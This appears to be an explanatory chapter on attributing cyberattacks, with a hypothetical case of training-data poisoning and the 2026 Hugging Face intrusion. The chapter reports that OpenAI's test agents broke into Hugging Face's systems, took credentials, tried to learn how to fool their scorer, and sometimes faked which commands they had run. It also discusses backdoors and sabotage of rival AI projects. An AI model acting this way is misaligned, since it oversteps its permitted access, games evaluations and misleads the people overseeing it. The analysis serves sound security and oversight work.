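Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide attribution into three levels. At the tactical level, analysts ask how the attack worked. At the operational level, they piece together the whole campaign and build a profile of the attacker. At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why. Work can start at any level. For example, a political crisis may lead technicians to look for an intrusion that triggered no alarm.

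Confidence usually falls as the questions become broader. A log may settle which account uploaded a file, but a claim about motive depends on assumptions and judgement. More technical detail does not necessarily help, because malicious code rarely reveals a motive. Investigators need other sources. When US agencies investigated Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions discovered in 1998, they combined computer evidence with intercepted communications and human informants. They also studied old aerial and satellite images of suspected buildings for signs of new communications equipment. They eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty, but a private AI company has no comparable sources.

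Analysts often use working hours and language to support a suspicion. Rid and Buchanan describe a US indictment of five Chinese military officers whose malware contacted its servers only during working hours in Shanghai, with a break for lunch. A careful attacker can easily imitate both clues, but the resources an attack required are much harder to fake. Stuxnet's makers had to test it on the type of centrifuge Iran used, and few governments could have obtained one. In the payments case, the investigator should likewise ask who could have known the name of the firm's private library.

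*A Guide to Cyber Attribution*, published by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence in 2018, tells analysts to examine the attacker's habits, infrastructure, malware and intent, along with outside sources such as reports from security companies. It treats habits as the most important because they are harder to change than tools. Analysts must also state their confidence. High confidence requires evidence that leaves no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence requires a clear and convincing case, with only circumstantial support for the alternatives. Low confidence means that most of the evidence supports one conclusion but important information is missing.

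*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) describes each event in an attack by its adversary, infrastructure, capability and victim. An analyst who knows one of these uses it to look for the others. In the payments case, the victim is the payments firm, the capability is a way of poisoning training data, and the infrastructure is the set of accounts that published the poisoned code. Those accounts may have published other code, which could lead the analyst to more victims and eventually to the adversary.

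The model also separates the operator, who carries out the attack, from the customer, who stands to benefit from it. They may be the same person, or the operator may be a contractor who doesn't know what the customer wants. Rid and Buchanan warn that the model's formal notation can make conclusions look more precise than the evidence allows.

### Naming a machine, a person, an organisation or a sponsor

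A headline that "hackers from country X" attacked a company may mean only that the traffic came from a server there. Investigators need different evidence to identify the machine, the person, the organisation and the sponsor behind an attack.

| Named party | Evidence that might support it in the payments case | What could still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The internet address that uploaded the poisoned code | Who was using the machine |
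| Person | Login records, payment details or a seized computer | Whether the person acted alone |
| Organisation | Employment records, shared tools or messages between colleagues | Whether an outsider ordered or paid for the work |
| Sponsor | Instructions, payments or intercepted conversations | What the sponsor hoped to gain |

Rid and Buchanan describe how a researcher traced an alias to an organisation. In 2014, Nathaniel Hartley of the security company CrowdStrike was studying intrusions by someone using the name "cpyy". Registration records connected the alias to a man called Chen Ping. Hartley then found Chen's online photo album, which included a folder named "office" with pictures of military hats, equipment and buildings. The pictures matched the Shanghai headquarters of a unit of the Chinese army. Rid and Buchanan find this evidence convincing because it combines several sources,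 although they report that some leading security companies are more sceptical of research into online aliases.

Governments can deliberately make it harder to trace an attack from the organisation that carried it out to the sponsor. Cantil's *Honing cyber attribution* discusses how a state can hide its role by leaving the work to people outside the government. Investigators may also wrongly conclude that an attack had a sponsor. Rid and Buchanan imagine that Saudi officials discover that local Shia activists carried out the 2012 attack on Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. Officials who were prejudiced against the activists might assume that Iran had ordered the attack, even without evidence that the activists had any contact with Iran.

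### Comparing rival explanations

Analysts who start with a favourite suspect tend to notice the evidence that fits. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed analysis of competing hypotheses to counter this. The analyst lists every plausible explanation before judging any, then checks each piece of evidence against all of them. Evidence that fits every explanation does not help the analyst choose between them. The analyst prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, which may differ from the one with the most evidence for it.

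The payments case might produce the following table (the findings are invented):

| Finding | Thieves | A competitor of the coding company | A foreign intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw lets outsiders into the payments firm | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Nobody used the flaw for eight months | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |
| The poisoned repositories took two years to build | Fits poorly | Fits poorly | Fits |

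The intelligence service ranks first because no findings count against it, partly because almost any evidence would fit a patient, well-funded attacker. An investigator who follows the procedure mechanically will favour whichever explanation is hardest to contradict. To make the comparison fair, the investigator should decide what evidence would count against a state, such as a ransom demand or a clumsy mistake, and then look for it.

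The procedure also cannot select an explanation that is missing from the list, such as that the flaw was an accident or that a researcher planted it for an experiment that got out of hand.

There is limited evidence that analysis of competing hypotheses improves judgement. In a 2019 experiment by Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel, 50 intelligence analysts worked on a problem, some using the procedure and some not. Those trained in it often skipped steps. The results on bias were mixed, and the procedure may have made the analysts' judgements less consistent. It may be most useful for producing a record that lets others check the reasoning.

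### What a motive can and cannot show

In an argument from benefit, an investigator infers that whoever gained from an attack was probably responsible. This reasoning has some force, because people rarely spend two years on an attack that does nothing for them. A motive can narrow a long list of suspects, and knowing what the attacker wanted can help a victim prepare for the next attempt.

But motive helps to choose between two suspects only if one has a stronger motive than the other. Thieves, a competitor and a foreign intelligence service could all gain from the login flaw. If all three would be equally tempted, motive doesn't change the odds between them. An investigator who considers only the competitor's motive will feel more confident that the competitor did it, without having learned anything about which suspect is more likely.

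The argument is also weak because gains can be accidental. When a coding assistant fails, every other company that sells one may win customers, even if none of them caused the failure. An important system has so many rivals and enemies that almost any failure will help somebody. The investigator should therefore ask who could have expected, before the attack, to benefit from it, and who had the access and skill to carry it out.

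The damage may also differ from what the attacker intended. Rid and Buchanan observe that a small power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something much larger, or an accident caused by an intruder who was only looking around. Each explanation would suggest a different beneficiary.

Even when a substitution test shows whom a hidden behaviour favours, someone else may have planted the behaviour to frame that party. This tactic becomes more useful as people rely more on who benefits to infer who is responsible.

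### The value of a clue that somebody could have planted

Suppose an investigator has two equally likely suspects, A and B, and finds a comment in the poisoned code that is typical of A's programmers. The comment would appear with probability 0.2 if A were guilty and 0.01 if B were. (All these numbers are invented.) The clue favours A by

0.2 / 0.01 = 20 to 1,

which makes the probability of A's guilt about 95%.

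This assumes that B would leave the comment only by coincidence. If B would forge it one time in ten, the probability of seeing it when B is guilty becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109.

The ratio is now 0.2 / 0.109, or about 1.8, and the probability of A's guilt is only 65%. The ratio changed because the investigator's view of how B behaves changed, while the comment stayed the same.

| Chance that B would forge the clue | Probability of the clue if B is guilty | Odds from the clue |
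|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010 | 20 to 1 for A |
| 1% | 0.020 | 10 to 1 for A |
| 10% | 0.109 | 1.8 to 1 for A |
| 19% | 0.198 | About even |
| 30% | 0.307 | 1.5 to 1 for B |

Finding more clues of the same kind may not help. Suppose investigators also find a file name typical of A, with the same probabilities, and that the two clues appear independently unless somebody forges them. If nobody would forge them, together they favour A by 400 to 1. But a forger would probably plant both. The chance of finding both is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if A is guilty, and just over 0.1 if B is guilty and forges evidence one time in ten. The pair therefore favours B by 2.5 to 1. Most attackers leave few traces, so a complete set of easily forged clues should make an investigator suspect forgery.

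Nobody can measure precisely how often B forges evidence, but the investigator can estimate how hard a particular clue would be to forge. Adding a comment takes seconds, whereas forging years of login records at a hosting company would require breaking into that company.

### Olympic Destroyer and the copied header

The best-known planted clue in computer security was in malware used against the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. During the opening ceremony on 9 February, the malware, later named Olympic Destroyer, disabled the Games' Wi-Fi and website, and some visitors could not print their tickets. Security companies soon found that it resembled malware from North Korea, China and Russia.

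The strongest clue pointed to Lazarus, a hacking group that works for North Korea and is unrelated to the model edit of the same name. Microsoft's tools for building Windows programs add a block of data, called the Rich header, that records the versions of those tools used. Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky found that the header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component exactly matched one from an earlier Lazarus program. Such a match would normally be good evidence of a common origin.

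Kaspersky then compared the header with the rest of the program. According to the header, the programmer had used a version of Microsoft's tools from the late 1990s, but the code clearly came from a version released in 2010. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program into this one.

This removed the best evidence against North Korea but did not identify the culprit. Almost any other attacker could have gained from blaming North Korea, and North Korea could in theory have planted a bad forgery to clear its name. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over a series of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer. The prosecutors had much more to draw on than the malware, including evidence about the officers' accounts and their preparations for the attack.

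Motive would have been a poor guide to who attacked the Winter Olympics in February 2018. North Korea was a long-standing enemy of South Korea, the host, though the two countries' athletes marched together at the opening ceremony. Russia also had a grievance, because the International Olympic Committee had barred its team from competing under the Russian flag after a doping scandal.

An investigator can apply Kaspersky's check to a poisoned dataset by comparing clues from different sources. If the comments in the poisoned code are in one language but the submitting accounts' discussions with other programmers suggest another, someone may have added the comments to mislead investigators. Agreement between the clues is weaker evidence that they are genuine, because a more careful forger would have made them match.

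### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an unusual attacker, a system of AI agents, had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It used an AI model of its own to reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys, and found no sign of tampering with the public models in its library.

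Hugging Face could describe the attacker's tools but not the attacker. The agents seemed to run on software built for security research, and they worked from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The company did not know which language model controlled them. It suggested that the attacker had either bypassed the safety rules of a commercial model or used an openly available model without restrictions. It reported the intrusion to the police and other law-enforcement agencies.

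Both suggestions were wrong. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could attack software and had switched off some safeguards for the test.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the company connected the intrusion to its agents. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, after a security alert, OpenAI's staff investigated odd behaviour by agents in the test. They traced it to an account on another company's service, where the agents had been storing files. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among those files.

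OpenAI told Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Hugging Face had seen the same storage account in its own investigation, along with the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers. OpenAI announced the link the next day.

This is much stronger evidence than a time zone or a comment in code. The two companies had collected their records separately, and the records matched on several specific details, so an outsider trying to frame OpenAI would have had to plant consistent traces in both companies' systems. OpenAI also had little reason to invent a link that embarrassed it. The identification took four days from Hugging Face's announcement, but only because the organisation responsible checked its own systems and came forward.

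### Why the agents did it

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI said the models had broken in to get the solutions to the test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, corrected this explanation of the motive in August. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

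Some agents had been given impossible tasks by accident. They soon worked out how to produce the secret string that would count as proof of success, but they believed that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and reject a string obtained by cheating. They hoped that other test runs on Hugging Face would show them how to fool the scorer. METR understands that OpenAI's version of the test never checked those records.

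About 700 agents took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood Research employee who worked on the investigation, lists their reasons in a post. The most common was to learn about the scorer. Others were to get the solution to a particular task, or to get credentials and computing resources that the group could share.

Investigators of human attackers almost never have such direct evidence of motive. METR had about 1,300 records of agents' actions, including the reasoning they wrote as they worked. But there was far too much to read, so METR relied on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. METR and OpenAI agreed on the questions to investigate, but OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. In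 about 7% of the records, agents had faked results by making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the fakes METR saw were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed better ones.

### What the case does to the argument from benefit

In mid-July, an analyst asking who would benefit from Hugging Face's private data and credentials would have listed thieves, spies and competing AI companies. The list might have included OpenAI, but on the mistaken assumption that it wanted the data. The incident caused OpenAI a great deal of work and embarrassment. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

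The agents were trying to get a higher score on a test that most people outside OpenAI did not know was running. Nobody could have inferred that motive from the stolen data. To understand such an attack, investigators need to know what task the agents had and how their developer scored it.

The case also complicates the distinction between operator, organisation and sponsor. OpenAI built the agents, gave them the task and ran the computers, so it is correct to name it as the organisation. But no person carried out or ordered the intrusion. If investigators had found OpenAI's server name and stopped there, they could easily have accused the company of deliberately attacking a business partner.

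Investigators should therefore consider whether an AI agent exceeded its instructions, especially when an attack involves thousands of automated actions. One case does not show how common this is. Criminals and states can use AI agents too, and an attacker could make an intrusion look like a test that went wrong.

### Could rival states sabotage each other's AI projects?

The difficulty of identifying an attacker matters most when the suspects are governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter one another from racing to build AI far more capable than people. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

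Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state with a superintelligent AI could dominate its rivals, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded. They could start with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with weights or training data, and move on to open cyberattacks on power supplies or even physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, no state would try to race ahead. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this situation largely exists already, because AI projects are easier to sabotage than to protect.

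Critics doubt that the threat would work. In a 2025 commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment for an attack, whereas MAIM would require a state to attack first, over something its rival was building. Peter Wildeford argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states would struggle to agree on when a project had gone too far, to track its progress, or to be sure that sabotage would stop it. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a breakthrough in method may not need a huge new data centre that rivals could spot from above, so they might miss a real threat or attack because of a false alarm.

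Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to such criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that deterrence does not need perfect information or exact limits, and that states can learn a good deal about each other's projects through spying. They also argued that the alternatives to MAIM, such as an unrestrained race, are more dangerous. Nuclear deterrence also had to work with poor information, but nuclear states could at least usually tell whether an attack had happened, while the victim of an attack on an AI project may not know.

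Covert sabotage works best when the victim mistakes it for bad luck. This mistake is plausible because large training runs often fail, as Meta's 419 interruptions in 54 days suggest. But a state that blames its failed project on faulty hardware will repair the hardware and try again, so the sabotage delays the state without deterring it. To deter, the saboteur has to let the victim know that the failure was deliberate, which gives up some secrecy.

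A saboteur could send the victim a private warning and prove it is true by triggering a backdoor in front of them. That would show that the sender knew the trigger, but not that the sender had planted the backdoor. It would also help the victim find and remove it.

Stability depends partly on whether the victim can identify the culprit. A state that expects to be identified may hold back from sabotage for fear of retaliation. If it expects to stay hidden, it may act more freely, and its victim may punish somebody else.

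Asking who benefits doesn't help identify the attacker under MAIM, which assumes that all the rivals want to stop the leading project. If three states are in the race and one finds poisoned data in its model, both others have a motive. A fourth state might gain even more by poisoning the data and making two of its rivals blame each other. A victim that already regards one rival as its main enemy will probably suspect that rival whatever the evidence shows.

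No public case tests these claims, since nobody has shown that a state has altered the weights of a deployed model. Both sides therefore argue mainly from Stuxnet, nuclear history and judgements about how well AI companies protect themselves. It is fairly plausible that states could damage a rival's AI project, because they have damaged well-guarded computer systems before. It is much less clear that they could do so reliably, at the right moment, and in a way that leads the victim to the intended conclusion about who did it.

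### How much evidence each response needs

The coding company can repair its system without knowing who attacked it. It has to find every altered part, restore it from a trusted source and close the route the attacker used. If investigators are 65% sure that suspect A was responsible, the company should still protect itself against suspect B, since most precautions work against both. Identifying the attacker helps with repair mainly when it shows where else to look, for example if the same group had poisoned other datasets.

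A public accusation has no fixed standard of proof. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, notes that states have become better at attribution and that, contrary to a common belief, investigators have attributed much of the significant cyber activity. Governments must then decide when to accuse someone publicly. Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing more detail makes an accusation more credible and helps other victims defend themselves, but it can also expose secret sources. An accused group may stop its operation or change its methods. A wrong accusation harms an innocent party and makes the accuser's next accusation harder to believe. A company that is unsure who was responsible can publish the poisoned files and the accounts involved without naming a culprit.

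Prosecutors must name a person and prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, using evidence they can show in court. An intercepted conversation may convince an intelligence agency, but the agency may refuse to reveal it. Records of how investigators copied and stored the evidence matter most in a prosecution, because the defence can argue that somebody altered it.

For some crimes, the prosecutor must also prove that the defendant intended or knew that someone would benefit. US law defines economic espionage as stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent (Eichensehr, 2020), so proof that a foreign government gained would not be enough. A charge of deliberately damaging a computer system without permission generally requires no proof of a beneficiary, so it may be easier to bring against someone who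 poisoned a model.

A state needs evidence about who sponsored an attack before it retaliates. Under the widely accepted rules on state responsibility, a government is responsible for a private group's actions if the group acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. Evidence that the group worked from the government's territory, or that the government welcomed the result, is not normally enough. A state that takes countermeasures based on a mistaken attribution may itself break international law.

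There is no agreed level of confidence at which retaliation becomes reasonable. A government that retaliated against A when the suspicious comment had made it 65% confident would have about a one in three chance of hitting the wrong target. Whether that risk is acceptable should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Freezing a suspected official's bank account, for example, is easier to reverse than attacking a data centre. Waiting can also make the attribution much clearer. On 16 July, Hugging Face could not name its attacker, but by 20 July it had a good explanation that involved no hostile state.
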